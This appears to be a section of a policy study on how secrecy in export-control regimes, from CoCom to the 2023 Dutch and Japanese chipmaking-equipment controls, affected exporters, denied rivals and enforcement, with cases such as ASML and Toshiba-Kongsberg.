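The American government was often slow to publish revisions to its control list. In 1989 it published five sets, which affected 62 entries. Half of the entries came out at least two months after the date CoCom had set, 28 of them two months late and three of them seven months late. The Commerce Department mostly blamed the two-month delay on review by other parts of the government, including the White House budget office, which had only just joined the process. The Dutch said they needed one or two weeks to make such changes, the Germans one to three weeks and the Japanese one to four.

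The delays would have mattered less if firms had known what was coming. American officials generally marked CoCom information "COCOM restricted" rather than classifying it for national security reasons. The label had no formal definition and came with no guidance on how to treat the information, and the State Department official responsible for CoCom had asked the department's lawyers for an opinion on its status. In the meantime, officials treated everything from the list talks as restricted, so negotiators and members of the technical advisory committees could tell companies nothing until a change appeared in the Federal Register.

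The other four governments were less guarded. Dutch officials often telephoned firms about important changes, published a weekly newsletter and met the main business federation every month. German and Japanese officials answered companies that called to ask how a meeting had gone. The British gave advance notice to everyone a change might affect, including their own customs officers, who had to learn the new rules.

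All five governments belonged to the same committee and had informally agreed to the same confidentiality, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. American firms knew less than their competitors because their government interpreted the confidentiality most strictly.

### The oscilloscope makers

One case in the GAO study shows what the difference could cost. It concerns oscilloscopes, instruments that engineers use to display electrical signals.

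1. Between April and July 1989, CoCom finished its second round of talks on about 29 entries, which probably included the oscilloscopes. According to the State Department, changes rarely altered in substance after the second round.
2. In July, British and Dutch manufacturers began marketing oscilloscopes in some of the countries to which CoCom still restricted sales, because they expected the controls to end in October.
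3. An American manufacturer of the same type of product heard about this from its European subsidiary. It applied for temporary licences so that it could demonstrate its own equipment, and the US government at first refused.
4. On 1 October the changes took effect.

GAO put the foreign firms' advantage at two months. CoCom's procedure made some delay unavoidable. After the second round, a drafting group tidied the text, and each government then had 45 days in 1989 (normally 30) to object. If none did, the new list took effect 15 days later. A change that the members had effectively settled therefore took at least 60 days to take effect, and GAO found that these entries took between 60 and 150 days. Prompt publication would not have closed the gap. The United States published one set of 29 entries that year, probably the October set, within four days of the effective date.

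None of this was a breach. GAO did not find that the British and Dutch firms had shipped anything early, though it did not record whether they needed licences to demonstrate their equipment. The American firm obeyed its government and fell behind its competitors. It was lucky to have a subsidiary in Europe, since many American exporters had no one there to keep them informed.

The case supports early notice only when governments are loosening controls, which is what GAO mainly studied. When governments are tightening them, two months' notice lets firms ship as much as they can and lets buyers stock up, as Chinese chipmakers did before October 2022. Governments then have a good reason to say nothing until the rule takes effect.

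### Unannounced exceptions

American firms also did not hear about exceptions. When CoCom let a European company sell a controlled product to Eastern Europe, that company knew the policy had changed, and other European makers might know too. The US government told only the relevant Commerce Department officials, so that they could handle similar American applications in the same way. An American firm might therefore have got the same approval, but it had no way of knowing that it was worth applying.

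The Commerce Department also kept its precedents secret. When it first approved the sale of a few personal computers built around the 386 chip to the Soviet Union, the chip was still under export controls. Other computer makers could then hope for similar approvals, but only the applicant learned of the decision.

According to the State Department, CoCom had no policy against publishing exceptions as long as governments protected companies' business data. The Commerce Department hesitated because American law protected the information in licence applications. One of its senior lawyers thought it could legally publish the general type of product and the destination without naming the parties or the model. That would have hidden the seller of a personal computer, but so few companies made supercomputers that even a vague notice about one would have pointed to the seller. The Dutch ministry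 gave much the same reason for leaving ASML's immersion machines out of its export figures.

In May 1990 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved a bill that would have made the government publish CoCom's decisions.

### How ASML read "most advanced"

Even a public announcement can leave a firm unsure which products it covers. Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March 2023 named the "most advanced" immersion lithography tools without defining them. The same day, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it had received no further information about the exact definition of "most advanced". It took the phrase to mean "critical immersion", which it had defined at its own investor event as the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines.

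ASML might have signed contracts for machines it could not ship if it had read the phrase too narrowly, or turned away orders for older machines it was still free to sell if it had read it too broadly. Its guess was right, and when the order came out in June, ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) put the boundary exactly where the company had put it in March.

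Most firms would find it harder than ASML to anticipate unpublished terms. ASML is the only Dutch maker of advanced lithography machines, and officials may well have drawn the line with its products in mind. The company also based its financial forecast partly on its "expectation of the Dutch government's licensing policy", which the government had not published. The minister also mentioned deposition tools, and a smaller supplier of those would probably have had much less information.

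In 1990 a Dutch embassy official said the government kept in direct touch with its key firms. By 2023 the ministry had either become more guarded with its most important exporter or not yet settled on the definition.

### Letters to one firm

An "is informed" letter binds only the firm that receives it, and the government need not tell anyone else. In each letter, the US export control agency specifies which goods or activities need a licence, how it will review applications and how to submit them, according to its guidance to exporters, BIS (2024). A recipient who ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as a firm that breaks a published rule. BIS can also give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days, according to its regulation *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end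 use controls*.

A firm that receives a letter is in some ways better informed than one that reads a public rule. ASML could read every threshold in the Dutch order of 2023 but not the criteria for granting a licence, whereas an American firm should learn both from its letter. Firms that don't receive a letter are at a disadvantage.

In 2022 the Commerce Department sent such letters to the toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, and then to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's requirement came on 26 August and took effect immediately, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). Freifeld and Alper (2022), in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs*, named Intel and the start-up Cerebras as pursuing the same market. The letters to Nvidia and AMD did not restrict those two companies, and this remained so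 for six weeks, until Washington published its rules on 7 October.

The department had a reasonable defence for using these letters, because regulations take a long time to write. A senior official said it generally tried to turn the letters into regulations afterwards. But letters are a poor basis for cooperation with other suppliers. Clete Willems, a former trade official in the Trump administration, told Freifeld and Alper that coordination with allies favoured broader regulations, because other governments can replicate them.

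#### The chip-design software letters of 2025

Firms can receive their letters at different times. BIS wrote to Cadence, which sells chip-design software, on 23 May 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025). The reported terms required a licence for certain design software and technology if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Siemens, a German competitor, said the government had informed the industry the same day (Schnitger Corporation, *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China*, 2025).

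The third big competitor, Synopsys, had no letter yet. On 28 May it discussed its financial forecasts with investors, and its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, disputed a report that Washington had told all three companies to stop selling to Chinese clients, according to NBC DFW. The letter came the next day, and Synopsys (2025) suspended the forecasts. For six days, Cadence and probably Siemens were under a restriction that did not bind Synopsys. BIS could have avoided this by writing to all three on the same day.

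Synopsys then told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders until it had further clarification, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). Some of this may have been over-caution, but if Synopsys's letter resembled Cadence's, the company needed a licence for most of those sales anyway. Cadence also called the requirements "complex" and asked BIS to explain them, so even recipients did not fully understand what they had to do. BIS withdrew the restrictions by early July.

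#### Customers and colleagues

Customers may not know about a letter either. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the speeds at which a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips. Nvidia (2025) disclosed this on 15 April in a public filing to the US stock market regulator.

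*Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (The Financial Express, 2025) cites two people as saying that, in the six days between, major Chinese cloud companies were still expecting their H20 deliveries and Nvidia's sales team in China did not appear to know either. Nvidia had taken $18 billion of H20 orders since the start of the year. Its competitors learned of the bandwidth test only because Nvidia is a listed company and had to tell its investors. A privately owned chip designer could probably have kept the test secret.

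### The evidence on accidental breaches

Unequal treatment is easy to document because the firms it hurts complain. Exporters told GAO about missed sales, and the dates of the letters to chip companies show the same problem. The evidence for over-caution is weaker. GAO was concerned that American firms would not pursue newly legal sales, but it did not count the sales they missed, and Synopsys's halt may have been mostly required.

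There is almost no evidence of accidental breaches caused by secrecy. GAO's study is much more about lost sales than violations, and it describes no firm that broke a rule because the government had kept it secret. This is partly to be expected, since governments generally publish a control or send a letter before they enforce it. CoCom's most notorious breach, by the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, was deliberate. But GAO was also unlikely to hear about accidental breaches, because exporters usually keep quiet about illegal sales, though they will gladly tell an auditor about lost ones.

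A firm that has received no letter can still break the rules by accident, because the general rules apply to it too. Under the American regulation on chip factories, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its goods will go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, whether or not BIS has warned it. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. If BIS writes to only one toolmaker about a particular factory, other toolmakers have to work out for themselves what the factory makes, and they could get it wrong. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring a licence for chipmaking equipment and software even when the seller does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips, so sellers must sometimes seek licences for factories that do not make them.

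Secrecy can also let goods through without anyone breaking the law. In March 2024 BIS began sending some companies an unpublished list of nearly 700 foreign suppliers that had been diverting to Russia goods needed for weapons. A spokesperson declined to say why BIS had not published the list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). An exporter who had not seen it could sell to one of these suppliers in good faith, and might well commit no offence, but the goods could still end up in Russia.

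The usual reason for hiding such names is to protect intelligence sources, but that reason was weak here because BIS had taken the names from commercially available data. BIS later urged all exporters of these goods to check their customers against a public database, run by a research group in Britain, that includes many of the same names.

The strongest sign of accidental breaches in recent American practice comes from a published rule. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer's offices were elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of this requirement into a new worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters then had to work out whether the part that had moved still applied.

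Enough of them asked that BIS replied a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had. BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, and said that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had. It evidently thought some firms might have misread the rules. BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

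## Whether secrecy hinders the country being denied

Secret terms that confuse exporters may still be worthwhile if they confuse the rival more. A rival might use a published control list to decide what to buy, or buy what it needs before controls it has heard about take effect. Secrecy helps only if the rival can't learn the terms some other way, and often it could.

### Working out CoCom's list

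Anyone could reconstruct CoCom's secret industrial list by removing items from the published American list, then check the result against the lists that some other members published. Those lists were virtually identical to CoCom's, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

Researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre used published national lists and private interviews in 1979 to count the items on CoCom's embargo list. They arrived at 285 in January 1952, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976, with no figures for several years in between.

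Much of the list was readable even in the 1950s. The CIA's 1956 inventory of control lists gives CoCom's editions up to August 1954 as Secret and the edition of December 1955 as Confidential. It also includes unclassified documents with much the same contents:

- **The American Positive List.** CoCom's members approved a major revision on 16 August 1954, and the Commerce Department published matching changes in bulletins dated 26 August and 16 September.
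- **Britain's list of October 1954.** Britain amended it in August 1955 to take in the changes CoCom had made since the previous September.
- **A British order of March 1953.** This named the goods that ships could not carry to China and North Korea, and corresponded in general to the allies' lists.

A Soviet trade official who read these documents would have been between ten days and eleven months behind CoCom's members, and would have had a lot of tedious matching to do. The Commerce Department had already matched CoCom's items to the corresponding entries in the public American list, in a table it classified Secret.

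Subtraction showed what CoCom controlled at the time, but not what it was about to control. Members never published their list-review decisions or the arguments behind them. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit their proposals at least four months before the talks began, and the talks took two rounds. So for many months the members knew which items each government wanted to add or drop, while outsiders had no public list from which to infer this.

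Outsiders also couldn't see the technical assessments. For every item under review, American task groups compared how well Communist, neutral and CoCom countries could make it. They also assessed how easily a buyer could find a substitute and whether an engineer could work out the technology by taking the product apart. A Soviet planner would have learned much more from those assessments than from the list.

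### What CSIS worked out in 2023

The 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools is a harder test because it had no published list to subtract from. CSIS tried to infer the understanding's terms from what Dutch and Japanese companies sold, what the American rules of October 2022 covered, and what Dutch law allowed.

CSIS inferred the likely limit for lithography machines mostly by elimination. The Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV scanners for China, so those were easy to include. I-line machines dated from the 1980s and were no use for advanced chips, so they could be ruled out. That left three types, and China's leading lithography company, SMEE, was already marketing the two older ones. SMEE's machines were far worse than Dutch or Japanese ones, but controls make less sense when the buyer has a domestic substitute. Two American studies from 2021 had also singled out EUV and argon fluoride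 immersion machines as the ones to withhold. CSIS therefore put the limit at immersion.

| What CSIS inferred | What the governments later published | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The allies would not replace withheld American tools | Dutch controls on three kinds of deposition tool; Japanese controls on 23 types of equipment | Yes, but sources had already confirmed this to CSIS |
| The lithography limit would be at immersion machines | The Dutch order covered only the newer immersion machines until September 2024; Japan's list began at argon fluoride | Mostly |
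| The Dutch would not need a new law | A ministerial order | Yes |
| The Dutch would use Article 4 of the EU regulation | They used Article 9 | No |
| The deal might also cover materials and chemicals | Lists of equipment, plus the films that protect EUV masks | Mostly not |
| Licensing would depend on who owned the Chinese factory | No criteria | Unknown |

CSIS inferred the restricted items well, but the legal details less well. A Chinese buyer cared mainly about the items and could have followed the same reasoning from the same public documents. It would then have made sense to get immersion lithography machines quickly.

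The remaining secrecy might have led such a buyer to waste some money. CSIS's limit covered ASML's older 1970i and 1980i machines, which needed no Dutch licence until September 2024, so a buyer who relied on it could have hurried purchases that weren't urgent. But the uncertainty was short, because ASML published its own correct guess less than six weeks after the talks ended. CSIS did not predict the overlay accuracy test that separated the older machines from the newer ones, or when the rules would start.

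### Where Soviet shopping lists came from

If a rival ever shopped from Western control lists, the Soviet Union is the best place to look, because Western governments obtained a good deal of information about how it chose what to buy or steal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes the system:

1. Designers in 12 defence industries asked for the Western documents and equipment they wanted.
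2. The Military Industrial Commission, whose members ran the main defence ministries, turned these requests into a list of requirements. It often included the maker's name and the most it would pay.
3. The commission assigned the requirements to the KGB, to military intelligence and to other collectors, such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade.
4. Each year it reported what the collectors had obtained and how much research this had saved.

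Some requests were very specific. One asked for documents on particular models of the IBM 370 computer, and another for a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. The commission issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements a year, and the collectors fully or partly met about a third of its requirements each year.

Soviet designers followed Western technology closely because the rules required them to compare every major project with the best foreign equivalent. They could tell that they wanted an IBM manual without seeing a control list. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents they received each year were unclassified. Some came from scientific conferences and public databases, and NASA papers were their most important unclassified source on aerospace. Unlike a control list, which only names technologies, these documents explained them.

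The National Academies reported a Soviet estimate that about 70 percent of the items acquired in the West were under export controls for national security. This overlap could mean that the Soviets used Western control lists to choose what to acquire, or that officials on each side independently identified the same technology as useful for weapons.

Soviet bloc buyers knew what the West controlled, and they seem to have used this knowledge to choose how to get goods. A buyer could learn that an item was embargoed by asking for it and being refused. *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, an entry on a Czech archive's website, explains that Czechoslovak state companies sent their requests for embargoed technology to the Interior Ministry, whose foreign intelligence branch then looked for it. In December 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, asked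 for more resources to buy high technology because of CoCom's measures, according to Chronik der Mauer, a German chronicle of the Berlin Wall. The National Academies found that the Soviet Union also bought some goods legally in countries outside CoCom, such as personal computers made in Taiwan and South Korea.

The Pentagon evidently saw little danger in naming the technologies. The main text of its 1985 report, which it approved for public release, ends with a table of the equipment it expected the Soviets to pursue next, from chip testers to robotics. The Pentagon worried much more about public databases and suggested removing sensitive government documents from them, though it admitted that this might slow American research.

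The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls, so it had reason to stress every Soviet advantage. But it had published a list of critical technologies less than a year earlier, so it may not have looked hard for evidence that such lists did harm.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

That list began in the Export Administration Act of 1979, in which the U.S. Congress told the Defense Department to identify know-how and equipment whose export would permit a significant advance in a rival's weapons. The list had to be specific enough to guide licensing officials, and the department had to publish it "in an appropriate form" by October 1980.

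For several years the department decided that the appropriate form was a mostly classified one. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1983 update, *Technology and East-West Trade*, records a classified first version in January 1980 and a second in November 1981. The second was 800 pages long, and the public could read only its table of contents. By 1983 the list had four volumes. The first covered 460 technologies in 18 chapters, and the other three gave background such as each technology's military significance, foreign countries' existing capabilities, and how the technology might reach them.

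On 15 November 1984 the Pentagon published the list. *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* (Halloran, 1984) reports its explanation that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list and raised "unjustified fears" among academics and the public about its scope. The Pentagon also hoped that publication would encourage people to withhold critical technology voluntarily, which was hard to do when they had to guess what was on the list. The published version left out cryptography and nuclear power and did not give the military rationale for any item.

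It was sensible to publish the names of the technologies and keep the explanations secret. A rival learns very little from seeing "directed energy" in a table of contents. If it also reads why a particular manufacturing process matters to American weapons, and which countries can't yet manage it, it learns where to concentrate its effort. The names were also less revealing than they looked, because one of the department's criteria for including a technology was that the CIA expected the Soviets to try to acquire it. In those cases, the Soviets mostly learned from the published list that the Americans had correctly guessed their interests.

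There is no direct evidence on whether Soviet buyers used the published version. The Soviet figures in the Pentagon's 1985 report stop in the early 1980s, so they are no help on this question. The National Academies panel, which saw classified intelligence, could not identify any overall change in the Soviet bloc's efforts to acquire technology in the late 1980s. It also reported that the United States led in 15 of 20 militarily important technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. This is weak evidence that publication did little harm, since a list could have redirected the Soviet effort without increasing it, and the American lead depended on many other things.

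The list's later history suggests another reason why publication mattered little. *Defense Technologies* (GAO, 2006) states in its full title that the department's critical technologies lists "rarely inform" export control decisions. The department had continued to keep a restricted edition for registered users alongside the public one. According to GAO, in 2011 it cut the programme's budget from $4 million to about $1.5 million and stopped updating the list. It later took the public edition off the internet. A rival could have learned from either edition what American officials thought important, but not much about what they would refuse to license.

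### Buying before the deadline

Secrecy could help more with timing, because a rival that doesn't know controls are coming has no reason to rush its purchases. The Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips, before the West restricted it around 1980. The Pentagon's account doesn't show whether the Soviets saw the restriction coming or simply needed silicon.

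China had plenty of warning. Its chipmakers were already stockpiling equipment before October 2022, when the three governments had no agreed terms to hide.

ASML's quarterly results show how its sales to China changed after that. The company reports its total machine sales and the share that went to China, and the last column is the product of the two.

| Quarter | What Chinese buyers could know | ASML's machine sales to China |
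|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | Press reports of the deal from 27 January; a Dutch letter without thresholds on 8 March | About €0.4 billion (8 percent of the total) |
| April–June 2023 | Exact Dutch rules, but only on 30 June | About €1.3 billion (24 percent) |
| July–September 2023 | Exact rules throughout; licences required from 1 September | About €2.4 billion (46 percent) |
| October–December 2023 | Licences required, and ASML had them until the end of the year | About €2.2 billion (39 percent) |
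| January–March 2024 | The Dutch government had withdrawn part of a licence by 1 January | About €1.9 billion (49 percent) |

ASML's sales to China in 2023 came to about €6.4 billion, nearly three times the 2022 figure. Part of the increase was probably a rush to beat the deadline, but ASML told investors that most of the machines it delivered to China in 2023 filled orders from 2022 or earlier. For two years it had met fewer than half of its Chinese orders, and it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. A Chinese firm that read about the deal in January 2023 could have pressed for early delivery, but it could hardly have ordered a machine and received it by September.

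Most of the machines were probably also older models that needed no Dutch licence. In January 2024 ASML expected the export restrictions to cost it 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China. If the restrictions would have stopped a similar share of its 2023 sales there, those sales were worth about €0.6 billion to €1 billion. This estimate is rough because ASML doesn't publish its sales to China by model.

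The Japanese figures look even less like a rush to buy before a deadline. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023, and in each of the next three quarters at least half of its exports of chipmaking machinery went to China, according to Japanese customs data. Most of this was presumably equipment that the controls didn't cover, although Chinese firms may have been buying it in case the next round of controls did.

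The sales figures can't separate the effect of leaks from the effect of published notice, because both fall within the same few quarters. The dates are more useful:

- The leak in January gave Chinese buyers about six weeks' warning before the Dutch government confirmed its plans.
- The published order gave them two months with the exact thresholds before licences became compulsory.
- The time spent writing the rules, together with the licences that let ASML go on shipping until the end of the year, gave them about eleven months in which they could still receive the machines.

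The delay in imposing the Dutch controls helped Chinese buyers more than either the leak or the advance notice did. If the three governments had kept the January agreement secret and the Dutch had published their order on the day it took effect, Chinese firms would have lost the first two advantages, but ASML could still have delivered the machines they had ordered in 2022. If the Dutch had instead announced the controls on 27 January and refused licences from that day, everyone would have known the terms, but the machines would have stayed in the Netherlands.

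Publicity caused part of the delay, though, because the Dutch chose to write a public order with exact thresholds, which took longer than sending ASML a letter would have.

Warning matters more for goods that ship within weeks, such as Nvidia's H20 chips. But not telling Chinese customers about the restriction in April 2025 added little to its effect, because Nvidia could no longer ship to them without a licence.

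### What secrecy did protect

Firms have to know a threshold to obey it, and they may use that knowledge to design products that fall below it. After Washington published its chip limits in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of one of its best chips with the connection between chips slowed to below the limit. Nvidia could have done the same if it had received the threshold in a confidential letter.

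Secrecy worked better for information that exporters didn't need, such as the proposals in CoCom's list reviews and the military reasons behind the Pentagon's list.

Western governments also gained from hiding how much they knew about Soviet requirements. In the early 1980s they obtained the "Farewell papers", which showed what individual Soviet defence ministries had asked for and received. From late 1983, according to Chronik der Mauer, the CIA used businesspeople in East-West trade to pass faked or incomplete technical papers to Soviet scientists, including plans for gas turbines and microchips. That could work only while the Soviets trusted what their collectors brought home. By 1985 the Pentagon had published many of the Soviet requirements in detail, evidently having decided that alerting Western companies mattered more than secrecy.

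The unpublished Dutch licensing policy is probably the best recent example of secrecy hindering the country being denied, because a Chinese chipmaker has to plan a production line around a machine without knowing whether the minister will later withdraw the licence for it.

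## Whether breaches can be found and punished when terms are secret

One supplier can defeat a technology-denial agreement by selling what the others withhold, so every member and every exporter has to expect to lose by cheating. A government or firm complies when

G < q × F

where G is its gain from a breach, q is the chance that somebody detects the breach and can prove it, and F is the penalty. (Governments make a similar calculation about exposure when they decide whether to join.) Suppose a forbidden sale would earn a firm $5 million and the penalty is $40 million. The firm loses by cheating only if the chance of detection is above 5/40, or 12.5 percent.

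For a firm, secret terms mainly lower q, the chance of being caught. A journalist or dock worker who sees a machine on its way to Leningrad can't recognise a breach without knowing that the machine needed a licence and that the government had not secretly granted one. The penalty, F, stays about the same, because courts can punish the firm under published national rules whatever its government has agreed with others. Secrecy can also raise G, the gain from a breach, since a firm that suspects its competitors of selling with private permission has less reason to hold back. Confidential channels between governments, however, help raise q, because they encourage officials to share intelligence about smugglers.

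For a government, secrecy mostly lowers F, the penalty for a breach. No court will punish a government for breaking an informal understanding, so the penalty is the anger of its allies, parliament and voters. Allies can't easily accuse it in public of breaking a promise it denies having made, and its parliament can't object to a breach of terms it has never seen.

### CoCom's quiet enforcement

CoCom's decisions had no legal force, and it had few people to check compliance. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes a secretariat of about a dozen people with an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Raanan notes that the committee did not police or investigate its members.

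Before a controlled item moved from one member country to another, the importer had to give the exporter a certificate from its own government, promising that the item would not be re-exported without permission. This system helped governments catch goods that went missing inside the alliance, and it worked without a published list. But it did not help against a firm that lied to get a licence and then sold directly to the Soviet Union.

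A member could also defy the committee openly by claiming a "national interest exception" and going ahead with a sale the others had refused. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* cites a State Department official who said that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. Far more often, governments never brought a difficult case to the committee. Some decided they did not need to submit it, and others took it directly to other governments, as Britain did with its Harrier jets.

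The figures for ordinary exception requests, which Cupitt and McIntyre compiled, therefore cover only the sales that governments chose to submit:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

The members brought over a thousand sales a year to a committee they were free to ignore, which is some evidence that they took it seriously. The low refusal rate, 0.9 percent in 1974 and 2.9 percent in 1977, is harder to interpret. Governments may have screened out the bad cases before they reached Paris, approved nearly everything, or withheld the worst cases from the committee. Counting refusals also understates the committee's effect, because governments presumably withdrew some requests that they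 expected it to refuse. In 1976 they withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of exports that the committee approved that year.

American objections led to 30 of the 31 refusals in 1977. The other members may have seen no problem with each other's sales, or they may have been happy to let the Americans object. The figures don't show which, and they contain no information about breaches.

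One case shows how an unacknowledged breach could distort CoCom's decisions. According to Wrubel, the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington first refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It then reversed its decision, reasoning that the Soviets could get such presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that French firms had already exported comparable presses without asking the committee. CoCom still refused the American request because France had never admitted to the sales. France apparently faced no penalty, and Cyril Bath lost the order.

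Japan's government could be lenient too. Before 1980 the company Ishikawajima-Harima sold the Soviet Union a floating dock for $48.6 million. The dock could lift 80,000 tons, more than any other the Soviets had. Japan's Defense Agency warned that the Soviet navy might use it, but the trade ministry did not revoke the licence.

American officials knew about some of these breaches and kept quiet. They treated documents on violations by allied governments as highly sensitive, and according to Wrubel they overlooked evasions before 1987 because they feared pressure would break up CoCom. The Battle Act gave them a severe public penalty, the loss of American aid, but they never used it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Act may have had a milder deterrent effect through its published annual report on allied sales. France or Italy might have disliked appearing in that report even if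 they did not fear losing aid.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known breach began when John Walker, a spy in the American navy, told the Soviet Union that the United States was tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. In early 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, sought machines that could cut smoother propeller blades. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. C. Itoh, a large trading house, handled the export. A trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

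The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). A later order for four smaller machines brought in another $10.7 million.

CoCom's rules forbade the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once. The large machines had nine, so Toshiba Machine told the trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for civilian use at an electric utility in Leningrad. It described the smaller machines, which had five axes, as drilling equipment. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for less sophisticated machines.

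The two-axis model on the licence application did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned it, and no official noticed that the company had shipped something else. Soviet engineers came to Japan four times to inspect the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers went to the Soviet Union six times to install them. Two of the machines were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983.

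#### How the sale came to light

There are two accounts of the discovery, and both may be true. In the Japanese account, Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow demanded money for his silence in December 1985, got none, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they pieced the case together from a series of clues. According to King's College London, one clue was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Toshiba Machine's managers burned incriminating documents after the Japanese and American governments found out. The public learned of the sale on 27 April 1987, when a Detroit newspaper printed the story.

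The publicity exposed other offences. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) reports that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Those governments then had to investigate their own firms, and found more violations.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. One Pentagon official thought the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged harm to the US Navy. Japan disputed the American view, and the Soviets were also making their submarines quieter on their own.

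#### Who paid for it

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year from 22 May 1987. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. C. Itoh could not sell machine tools to those countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a reprimand. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees. The company's president and three other executives resigned, as did the chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known about the sale. According to *The Return of Export Controls*, Japanese courts imposed a fine of $15,000 nearly a year later.

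Norway closed the Kongsberg trading company, charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities, and barred everyone who had taken part from working for Kongsberg again. It also began reviewing every export licence it had granted to Kongsberg since 1970.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Reagan administration let one Toshiba subsidiary's export licence lapse, audited the group's internal controls and tightened its review of defence contracts, according to a government paper in the files of the CIA (1987). The Senate wanted to ban imports from both groups for two to five years. The administration opposed the ban, partly because it feared that allies would become reluctant to take part in CoCom. American companies such as IBM and AT&T lobbied against it because they bought from Toshiba. Congress passed a sanctions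 law in 1988.

At a Heritage Foundation event in July 1987, while Congress was debating the sanctions, Senator John Heinz called the threat of losing the American market a "second-best" way to deter foreign violators, since American law did not reach them. In *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* (Heinz and Bryen 1987), he said that allied governments could not yet deter violators themselves, because many of their laws carried modest civil penalties and hardly any criminal ones, and some barred prosecution after only six months. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, said that Norway had six licensing officials and Japan ten. The market threat was weak against Kongsberg, which sold almost nothing in the United States.

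#### What changed

Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It created a council to review sensitive exports, planned to hire more inspectors and offered to pay more towards CoCom. Nearly three years later, the National Academies judged that Japan appeared committed to a far more rigorous and visible system than before. Norway's government proposed to extend the time limit for prosecuting violators from two years to ten, introduce random checks on companies and increase its licensing staff by about half, or three people by Bryen's count.

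CoCom itself changed less. Its members pressed each other harder to enforce their laws, and a subcommittee compared national procedures, but in 1991 Raanan still described CoCom as having no power to enforce anything.

#### Did secrecy matter?

The secrecy of CoCom's terms probably had little to do with this breach. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg clearly knew the rule, because they lied about the exact feature it covered.

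In May 1987 the Yomiuri described a memo in which a trade ministry official had explained to Toshiba Machine how to get around CoCom's provisions. If the memo was genuine, the company was getting private guidance on how officials read the rules. Published interpretive notes would have made that guidance less useful, but a dishonest official could have given useful advice about fully public rules too.

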